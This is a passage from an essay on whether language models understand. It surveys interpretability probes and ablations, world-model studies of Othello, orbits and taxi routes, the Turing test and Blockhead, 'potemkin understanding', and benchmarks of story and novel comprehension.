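All three studies concern general knowledge that models learned in training. A reader of Nadia's story also has to represent a new situation and update that representation as things happen. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. It uses short texts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed and moved. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

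The researchers probed the activations at the final "the" in the language model CodeLlama-13B. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box named at the end were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The model seems to collect the relevant facts when it reaches the question, instead of keeping track of every box throughout. It also handles removal with a shortcut, using a tag that suppresses the removed object's name regardless of the box. The researchers used this finding to predict new kinds of mistake, and the models made them.

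SAM, by contrast, built its chain of events before anyone asked a question. CodeLlama's method can still give correct answers, but it is less like having a picture of the scene in mind. The low score is not conclusive, because the linear probes might have missed an account the model stores in another form. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) also cautions that artificial tasks of this kind may not show how models process natural narratives.

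Experiments with characters' beliefs come closer to ordinary stories. In one classic plot, someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues gave such stories to two 7-billion-parameter models and used probes to read separately where the character believed the object was and where it really was. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. Bortoletto and colleagues later found that the representation of what the reader knows was fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief shifted when the wording changed in irrelevant ways.

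### Laws or local shortcuts?

A model can represent many facts correctly and still miss the law that connects them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures fit, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is

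F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance makes no difference. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

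They also tested models on Othello by assigning each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and training the models on a few examples. A model that relies on the board when learning something new should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. When the researchers trained a model to output the whole board, its boards often had some squares wrong but allowed the right set of legal moves. They concluded that such models often recover only enough of the board to predict what comes next. This is consistent with the results of the earlier edits, since a model can use its internal board to predict moves without using it to learn a new task.

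The result about planets depended heavily on the design of the model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues noted in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The model started with no information about which bins were neighbours, and even after training it had only a rough map of space. When the researchers supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, what the model encoded depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it encoded the shape of the orbit, Kepler's ellipse, almost perfectly, but the force in Newton's law less well. With only the last two, it encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999. The model given 100 positions predicted better over long stretches, so training did little to favour Newton's law. However, these results come only from probes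 and from simplified orbits.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best model chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets, and the model made many more mistakes when they forced it to take detours.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model and found a much better map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They could also edit the position so that the model behaved as if the taxi were next to its destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The evidence for streets was weaker. When they inserted an intersection's representation and supplied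 a move, the correct next intersection was activated more strongly than any other for 76.6% of streets.

Researchers traced most of the mistakes to errors in how the model represents its current position. The representations of 4,516 intersections overlap in a small part of its activation space. On long routes, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. Strengthening the right signal or removing the interference prevented many illegal turns. Strange mistakes and correct answers are therefore both weak evidence about whether a model has an internal map.

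Beckmann and Queloz argue that general methods and shortcuts usually exist side by side. In one experiment, a small model learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also began to get new sums right, because it had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the rotations. Researchers used ablation to measure each method separately. They switched off the rotation circuit to measure memorisation, and switched off everything else to measure the circuit.

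The mechanisms in larger models are less tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits. Researchers have also found circuits that follow the logical form of an argument, but implausible premises can activate other mechanisms that outweigh them. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and still count some of the mechanisms as forms of understanding. Their view fits the evidence better than a single verdict on the whole model, but it means that a good mechanism behind one answer is little evidence of how the model reached the next.

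### Similar representations from different data

If models trained on different kinds of data arrange their representations in the same way, the reason might be that the data come from the same world. Kim cites Huh and colleagues, who found that vision and language models became more alike internally as they grew larger and better. A 2025 study found a similar trend among scientific models trained on small molecules, inorganic materials and proteins.

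In 2026, Gröger and colleagues showed that the size of the networks can inflate the usual measures of similarity. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent overall convergence disappeared. But concepts close together in one model still tended to be close together in another, even when one model had learned from images and the other from text.

Kim says that the structure of the world best explains the match, because it is the only thing these training sets have in common. This claim is too strong for pictures and text, because people choose what to photograph and write about, and may favour the same subjects in both. The match is still hard to explain if a model's symbols have only arbitrary links to one another. Kim also grants that a model can track a structure without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

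### Components that respond to stories

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues looked for the parts of language models that deal with narrative. To rate how story-like a text is, they scored it from 1 to 5 on three dimensions taken from the narrative theorist David Herman and averaged the scores. The dimensions are agency (characters who act and experience things), event sequencing (the order of events) and world building (a setting that readers can imagine).

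The researchers studied attention heads (which move information between tokens), individual neurons and features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Features here are patterns that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model's overlapping activations. The researchers selected components whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a language model's ratings of how story-like 13,530 short texts were.

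They then tested the selected components on 394 other texts, which people had rated. They switched off each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting every text. The table gives the correlation between this damage and how story-like the text was, with the result for equally many random components in brackets:

| Model | Attention heads | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
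| GPT-2 Small | −0.01 (0.06) | 0.84 (−0.04) | 0.83 (0.01) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 (−0.06) | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.86 (0.07) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 (−0.06) | 0.65 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) |

The damage was selective in eight of the nine set-ups. The exception was the two attention heads in GPT-2. In Llama, switching off 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total, hurt the prediction of stories much more than the prediction of other texts. The correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.04 for random features. These correlations measure how selective the damage was, not how large it was. The effects for attention heads were weak in every model.

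Switching off the features also changed what Gemma and Llama wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a rider who hit a pothole. With the agency features switched off, it wrote instructions that began "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience". Two other language models scored the texts for agency on a five-point scale. Across many prompts, switching off all the selected features lowered Llama's score by 1.53 points, compared with 0.06 for random features.

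The researchers also tested whether the models could choose the sensible ending for a four-sentence story. In English, switching off the selected features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than switching off random features did. The difference was between 5.0 and 7.6 points in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. For Llama, it was 6.4 points in English, with no clear effect in the other languages. Accuracy on questions about personal stories also fell slightly, by 2.8 points for Gemma and 1.6 for Llama, but neither model showed a comparable loss on elementary science questions. Results on tests of made-up or false answers were mixed.

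Herman's theory only partly fitted the components. Removing the agency features reduced the event scores more than removing the event features did, and the world-building features had no selective effect on world building. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often mentioned characters or actions, but some of the features most closely tied to stories seemed to respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences.

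The ablations are good evidence that these sets of components help models process narrative, but weaker evidence for an internal model of what happens in a story. A component can respond to the fact that a text is a story without representing whether Nadia's soup was cold. Ablation made the models worse at choosing story endings, which suggests that the components do more than detect genre, but that choice may depend on style as well as events. Liu and colleagues also caution that their causal claims apply to whole sets of components, not to each one.

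### Is an internal map just more syntax?

Searle's defenders can accept all these findings. They can say that a direction in a list of numbers is one more symbol, and that the rules for using it involve only other numbers. A man who worked through Othello-GPT by hand would not learn that he was keeping track of a board. SAM also had an internal model of each story, and Searle still denied that it understood anything, so finding one in a language model cannot refute him by itself.

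However, Schank's students chose which symbol in SAM would stand for eating, so Searle could say that the symbol's meaning came from them. Nobody assigned a direction in Othello-GPT to "mine", and researchers found it only after looking for something else. Harnad's complaint about projecting meanings onto symbols is also weaker here. If people were only reading the board into the numbers, we would not expect them to predict the model's next moves so accurately after editing the numbers to change the board.

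To answer Searle's objection, researchers would still have to explain why the structure is about one thing rather than another. Beckmann and colleagues mention two conditions from philosophical work on representation: the structure must match the thing it represents, and the system must use that match. Their taxi model seems to meet both. But its map would also fit another city with the same streets, just as the word "water" on Twin Earth refers to a different liquid. This hardly matters for Othello, since a game with the same rules is still Othello, but soup is more than a pattern of relations. A fuller answer therefore needs a theory of how internal states connect to things outside the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer one based on causal links and on what training selected the states to do. Experiments that edit the model's internal states can support the part of that theory that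 concerns those states.

Anyone who rejects every such theory because the machine only computes has to explain how animals are different. Van Duijn and colleagues recall that rats took maze shortcuts they had never walked, which led Edward Tolman to conclude in 1948 that rats form maps of mazes. Someone who rejects these theories can't say that a rat's map is about its maze just because it matches the maze and guides the rat, since the taxi model's map does the same for Manhattan. Searle would have pointed to the causal powers of the rat's brain or to consciousness, but probes and ablation cannot yet test for either.

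## Can tests of behaviour show that a system understands?

Researchers need access to a model's activations to probe and edit it, and the companies behind the strongest models rarely give outsiders that access. Researchers without it have to judge from what the model writes, and many different processes can produce the same answer. A program that says Nadia did not enjoy her dinner may have worked this out from the story, or it may have stored the answer or learned that "no" is usually right for questions about restaurant customers. To tell these processes apart, a tester needs questions for which they would produce different answers.

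### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by conversation. He started from a game in which a man and a woman send typed answers from another room and an interrogator tries to work out which is the woman. He then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to identify the person.

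Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the test, although people often treat the figure as the pass mark.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 five-minute, three-player games in which an interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games when its instructions told it to play a shy 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly writes fewer than five words. Without this persona the figure was 36%, so interrogators were right 64% of the time. Even that result fulfilled Turing's prediction, about 25 years later than he expected. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025),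 some models still passed when the games lasted 15 minutes, though by a narrower margin, and another attempt at the three-player game had a contrasting result.

GPT-4.5 is unlikely to have understood English much better when it was using slang. The interrogators mostly did not test understanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than a real person each time. That is a good reason to think the test measures how human a model seems, but seeming human is different from understanding. For example, not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human.

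Turing described a more searching test, the oral exam, which he said can show whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the writer explains that the phrase means a typical one. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the writer could not rely on prepared answers for long.

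Some critics said that a machine might answer like this and feel nothing. Turing replied that we can't check other people's feelings directly either, and that we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". The other minds reply to the Chinese Room uses the same argument, and Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, agrees that in practice we all use some form of Turing test on each other.

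### A machine with every answer stored

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass any Turing test of up to an hour. Block said it nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers later called the machine Blockhead.

A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second speaker replies sensibly. For consistency, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

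Blockhead would answer the question about Nadia's dinner correctly, and any follow-up questions too. But it would not have worked anything out from the story, since one of the programmers did that long before. If Blockhead makes a clever pun, Block says, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Two systems could therefore give equally good answers to every possible question, while only one of them works out its answers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He didn't think the system has to work the way we do, and thought it would be chauvinist to deny that Martians are intelligent just because they process information differently.

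Nobody could build Blockhead. On a rough estimate that Block discusses, English has about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which allows

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies.

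He was right about the definition, but the machine's size matters if we treat good answers only as evidence of understanding. If a language model had 100 billion parameters and each could store a whole reply, it would still have replies to only one in 10,000 of the possible opening sentences. So a model that replies sensibly to whatever people type must be using methods that work for many different inputs. Blockhead shows that good answers do not guarantee understanding, but it gives us little reason to suspect that any real system works by looking up whole conversations.

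### The ELIZA effect

A program can also handle any input with general but very shallow methods. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist, had a ranked list of keywords. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It swapped "me" and "you" to turn remarks into questions. If it found no keyword, it could return to an earlier sentence that contained "my".

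Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his program, ELIZA, in private. People's tendency to see understanding in a program's replies is now called the ELIZA effect. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than they chose GPT-4o without a persona. However, some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude, rather than because its replies were fluent.

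Language models are far more fluent than ELIZA, so if a model seems to understand in conversation, that is weak evidence that it does. Researchers therefore prefer questions whose answers they can mark.

### How a high score can mislead

A test with marked answers doesn't rely on a judge's impressions, but its questions can contain clues to the answers. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested BERT, a language model from Google, on short arguments. One argument was that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. BERT had to pick the assumption the argument needed: that other search engines don't redirect to Google, or that they all do. It scored up to 77%, only three points below untrained people.

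Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct options. They added a copy of each argument with the claim reversed, so that the other option became correct and such words no longer helped. BERT's accuracy fell from 77% to the level of guessing, because its earlier score had depended on accidental patterns in the wording.

Contamination can also raise scores, because a model may have memorised the answer to a question in its training data. Testers can check for this by changing a familiar task so that the memorised answer is wrong. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. Van Duijn and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study, models' performance fell dramatically on altered tasks like this one. They also describe the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but,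 given the parent, cannot name the celebrity.

Even without cues or contamination, a test samples only a small part of what someone who understands a subject can do. A driving examiner watches someone park twice and infers that they can park elsewhere. This inference works because we know roughly how people's abilities are related, but it may fail for a language model.

### Potemkin understanding

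Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this worry into a definition. For a concept such as the haiku, let X be the set of all relevant texts, such as poems and definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone might think that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, not 5, 7 and 5, and would then get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few questions can catch all the usual human mistakes, and a smallest set of questions that does so is a keystone.

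A keystone is a set of questions that a person could answer correctly only if they understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, then an exam designed for people is not a valid test of models.

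The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
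| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write a new example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would give a rate of 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when completing a poem, and then correctly identified its own words as not rhyming.

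In another test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. In a final test, the models wrote questions, answered them and marked the answers. Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong. o3-mini did slightly worse than average on this test, although it had been one of the most consistent models on the previous one, so it is unclear whether the two tests measure the same weakness.

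*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. It also argues that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. This criticism is fair for the first task, the only one whose rate was doubled, but the post halves all three rates.

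The missing human baseline is the most serious problem. Some of the tasks are hard. In one, the model had to invent a game in which, at equilibrium, a player chooses between two actions with specified probabilities. Many people who can define such an equilibrium would get this wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but we can't tell from a few examples how common such mistakes are.

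Rhymes and syllables may also be an unfair test for models, which read tokens and don't hear words. The models wrote a correct example 60% of the time, so they may have had some grasp of the concepts. The results still show that a correct definition from a model is much weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a student.

### Newer models

The seven models were old by late 2026, but later tests have found related gaps. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot definitions that researchers had altered to make them false. "Standby redundancy", for example, means a spare component takes over when a primary one fails. The researchers deleted the words about the primary component, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 still accepted the definition when allowed to reason first. In 78 cases, both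 models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected.

In cases like these, the models seem to have filled in the missing part. That suggests they knew the right definition and missed that the one they were given was different. Human proofreaders make this mistake too, so it is poor evidence that a model does not know what a term means.

*KLEAR* (2026) compares Korean questions that need the same knowledge but differ in how much they require a model to apply it. None of the eight models tested did better at the highest level of application than at the middle one. When the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge, seven of the eight got at least 83% right at the middle level, but scores at the highest level ranged from 63% to 94%. A lack of facts therefore can't explain all the mistakes. However, people also find it harder to apply what they know than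 to recall it, so this decline is less strange than a model's failure to recognise an example it has just written. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) similarly separates naming a character's mental state from using it to predict what the character will do.

### Answers that nobody had written down

A model that only repeated its training data could not solve a problem that nobody had solved. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. Each answer was a number, or a short list of numbers, that would be very hard to guess. Five AI agents, which are models with tools for tasks such as running code, attempted every problem once with web search and once without:

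| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many of the problems were altered versions of published work. For one, a physicist changed a calculation about black holes from five-dimensional spacetime to four. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, as we would expect from a system that mostly retrieves. Astra and Opus solved the problem. The researchers also marked several of Astra's other answers wrong at first. They then found that Astra was right and the experts' own solutions contained errors, so Astra can't have copied those answers from the experts.

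Memory still played a large part. The agents did almost as well without web search, so they must have memorised much of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that problems leaked, because some experts used AI tools to solve their own. The problems required known techniques in new cases, and in the researchers' experience current agents are not good at choosing interesting problems or changing direction when one proves too hard. But progress has been very fast. As recently as February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) described its research-level problems as "mostly unsolved".

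The evidence from mathematics is stronger because the problems were famous and unsolved. As Chandra and colleagues note, AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the "dying percolation conjecture", about when random networks contain infinite clusters. A computer can check both proofs step by step. Nobody had thought of these proofs before, unlike Blockhead's puns, each of which one of its programmers thought of first.

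Some critics would still call this mimicry. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro compares them to Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, as imitation. The comparison proves nothing about machines, but it identifies a weakness in the charge. Critics who make it should be able to name some performance that would change their minds. If they mean that a model can only rearrange solutions it has seen, the new proofs refute the charge.

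These results are about the strongest evidence possible that a system understands in the behavioural sense, at least for mathematics and calculation in physics. They are also indirect evidence of understanding in the representational sense, because it is hard to see how a system could finish a long, original proof without keeping track of what it has established and what follows from it. But we cannot infer from a correct proof what form those representations take, or whether the same model also represents the facts of a story, such as who ordered the soup.

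Mathematics is also a favourable subject for a model trained mostly on text, because much of the meaning of a mathematical term lies in what we can infer from it. A proof about prime numbers is little evidence of whether the model's word "soup" refers to soup. The results also do not show whether anything in the model consciously grasps the proof.

### What makes a test informative

Suppose researchers want to know whether a program understands stories like Nadia's. Their test will tell them more if it includes the following:

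- Unseen material. The story should be new, and nobody should have discussed it online. Otherwise the program may remember the right answer.
- Altered versions. In one version the waiter reheats the soup, and in another Nadia leaves a large tip. The right answers should change with the facts and stay the same when only the wording changes. *PHYRD* (2026) does something similar in physics by pairing problems that reproduce published results with problems that change the theoretical conditions.
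- Use as well as definition. A program that can define sarcasm should also recognise it in Nadia's last remark, write a sarcastic remark of its own, and predict how the waiter will react.
- A human baseline. People should answer the same questions under the same conditions. If a third of careful readers also think that Nadia meant "unforgettable" as praise, a program that makes this mistake has not shown that it understands less than they do.

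## Do language models follow the events of a story?

Searle's two hamburger stories would make a poor test today. A current chat model will get both right, but it may have memorized the answers, which appear with the stories in many articles about the Chinese Room. Inferring what a story leaves out, as SAM did with its restaurant script, is still a good test of understanding if the story is new to the model.

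### What a reader has to keep track of

Psychologists think that readers build a situation model of a story, a mental representation of who is where, what they want and what caused what, and update it as they read. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 1993 that support this. In one of the stories, Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger. The order fits the sentences just before it but conflicts with her diet. Readers noticed such conflicts immediately, so they must have kept Mary's diet available while they read about other things.

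*STAGE* (2026), a test built on film scripts, identifies two further difficulties. The first is that facts change during a story. A couple who are engaged in the second scene may have separated by the ninth, so a question about the fifth scene must be answered from the facts at that point. The second is that characters know less than the reader. If the last scene reveals that the butler is the murderer, that cannot explain why the detective avoided him in the first scene. Both problems are worse in long stories, because the sentence that answers a question may be 300 pages away from the event it explains.

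### One question, three stories

A small example shows how a test can distinguish following a story from matching its words. The first story is close to one of Searle's: "Ines ordered a hamburger. It arrived burned to a crisp, and she left without paying." The question is whether Ines ate the hamburger, and the answer is probably no. A program could answer correctly if it had learned only that "burned to a crisp" and "without paying" usually appear with the answer "no".

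The second story keeps both phrases: "Ines ordered a hamburger and her sister ordered a steak. The steak arrived burned to a crisp. By the time the manager came over to apologise, there was nothing on Ines's plate but a smear of ketchup. He told them they could leave without paying." The answer is now probably yes, and the program that matches phrases gets it wrong. A reader has to recognise that the steak was the burned dish, infer from the ketchup that Ines ate her hamburger, and understand that the manager waived the bill as an apology.

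The third story adds one sentence after the steak arrives: "Ines handed her sister the hamburger and said she wasn't hungry." The answer is no again, although the plate is just as empty as before.

A model that gets only the first and third right may be answering "no" to everything. If it gets all three right, and many other sets like them, it is following events in the behavioural sense, which would be hard to do without representing some of those events. Getting all three wrong is harder to interpret, since the model might lack knowledge about restaurants or have misread the question. If a model succeeds here but fails when a hundred pages separate the added sentence from the ketchup, the failure is due to the length of the text rather than a misunderstanding of what it means to eat a hamburger.

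### Choosing an ending

Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues introduced the Story Cloze test in 2016. A program reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In one example, Karen's new roommate invites her to a concert, she happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. In one ending the two become good friends, and in the other Karen hates her roommate. People get almost every item right. The best program in the original paper chose correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

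The wrong endings were recognisable without the stories. Crowd workers had written them, and people write differently when they are trying to write a bad ending. In 2017 Roy Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on stylistic features of the endings, such as their length and wording. It chose the right ending about 72% of the time without seeing the stories, much better than the earlier programs that had read them.

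In 2018, some of the original researchers helped revise the test to reduce this bias. The 2017 result shows that a program can do fairly well on the original version without tracking characters or the causes and order of events. Liu and colleagues, who used a multilingual version when they switched off the narrative components of language models, describe the task as requiring a model to track all of these.

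Four sentences also leave very little to remember. NarrativeQA, published in 2018 by researchers at DeepMind and Oxford, has nearly 47,000 questions about more than 1,500 books and film scripts. People wrote the questions from plot summaries, and programs had to answer them from the full text. The questions therefore seldom matched the wording of the passages that answered them, so searching for shared phrases was less useful than in earlier tests. However, the scoring was based on how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, which could penalise a correct answer in different words. The books were also old and anyone could download them, which became a serious problem once models trained on much of the internet and might already have seen them.

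### True and false claims about new novels

In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent models from succeeding through memorised books or lucky guesses. Their test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, of which 63 came out in 2023 or 2024 and four are classics. People who had read a book wrote a true claim about it and a false one that differed as little as possible. In one pair, about the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that Nusis examines a mysterious key but cannot work out what kind of portal it opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" is really a cure for a poison, so a model cannot find a description of its portal in the book.

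A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and scores a point only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right on average. Always answering "true" gets half of the individual claims right but none of the pairs, so a model can score below chance. A model that labels 75% of individual claims correctly gets only about 56% of pairs right (0.75 × 0.75) if its mistakes are independent.

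GPT-4o had the highest score in 2024, 55.8%. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4% and Gemini Pro 1.5 scored 48.1%, and no model with public parameters beat chance. Human readers agreed with the labels for 148 of 152 individual claims, or 97.4%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, which are for pairs of claims. But if the 152 claims made up 76 pairs, and the four disagreements fell in different pairs, the readers would still have got about 95% of the pairs right.

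The models did worst on pairs that required combining information from across the book, averaging 41.6%, compared with 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 40.2% on NoCha, although it had scored 100% on a popular test of finding one unrelated sentence hidden in a long document, so finding a sentence is evidently much easier than following a plot. The models' explanations were often inaccurate even when their labels were right, so the scores probably overstate how much of the stories they had followed.

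### Books a model has already read

A model trained on a novel, or on its reviews and study guides, can answer questions about the plot without using the copy it is given. Changing the names does not reliably prevent this. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels in which other researchers had replaced the main names, it recognised the originals and identified the changes.

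Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, measured how common the problem is. They used a language model, with help from online plot summaries, to write 11,584 questions about 103 novels, then asked four strong models the questions without giving them the books. They discarded every question that any of the four got right. This removed most of the questions, and only 1,124 passed all the checks. No model scored more than 11.7% on those without the book.

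New novels avoid the problem only until models are trained on them or their reviews. Most of NoCha's books may therefore no longer be new to a model trained in 2026, even those published as late as 2023. Karpinska and colleagues planned to keep adding recent books for this reason, and they kept most of the claims private so that developers could not train on them. Unpublished stories are safer still, but someone has to write them for the test.

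The safest way to check whether a model uses the text is to run the test with and without it. In *STAGE*, removing the script lowered accuracy by 42 to 52 percentage points, while changing the names had only small and uncertain effects. The models must have relied heavily on the scripts, even though many of the films are well known.

### Whole novels and film scripts

By 2025 the best models had become much better at answering questions about whole novels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that year, answered 79.6% of the *SagaScale* questions correctly when given the complete book. Its accuracy stayed about the same for books of up to a million tokens. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Du and colleagues found faults in 5 of the 100 questions they checked by hand.

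The same model did far worse when it could not read the whole book. It scored 60.6% when it could search the novel repeatedly for relevant passages, and 50.1% when a search program gave it only three passages. A low score on a long book may therefore reflect what the model was given to read rather than its ability to follow the plot.

*STAGE* tests newer models on harder questions. Its 5,010 questions, most of which require connecting scenes, cover 151 English and Chinese film scripts averaging about 30,000 words. GPT-5.5 did best in the main comparison, with 62.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 61.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 61.2%. All three worked from scenes that a search program selected. Their scores are so close that the search probably caused many of their mistakes.

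Even when the search had found every scene that a question needed, 27 to 30% of the answers were wrong. Questions about time were the hardest, and the models answered fewer than half of them correctly even with the right scenes. They often failed to work out when something became true or how long it stayed true.

Another part of *STAGE* comes closer to what a reader does. At several points in the script, a model updates its notes on one character's goals, knowledge, relationships and circumstances. GPT-5.5 covered 74.5% of what was true of the character when it was given correct earlier notes each time, and 72.1% when it worked from its own earlier notes. Fewer than 1 in 200 of its claims about the character's current state contradicted the script. Its main failing was leaving things out, which is less damning than inventing them, since a person taking notes on a film would leave things out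 too. The main results include no human scores, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5.5 left out more than a person would.

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026), which first appeared in May 2025, reports worse results. It tested whether seven leading models of the time could summarise the plot of a novel, describe its world and report how much time passes in the story. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of the average book in NoCha. This does not necessarily conflict with Gemini's steady results on *SagaScale*. A model may need only a few passages to say who inherited the house, but it has to add up hints from every chapter to say how many months have passed. Models' weakness on the questions about time in *STAGE* fits this explanation.

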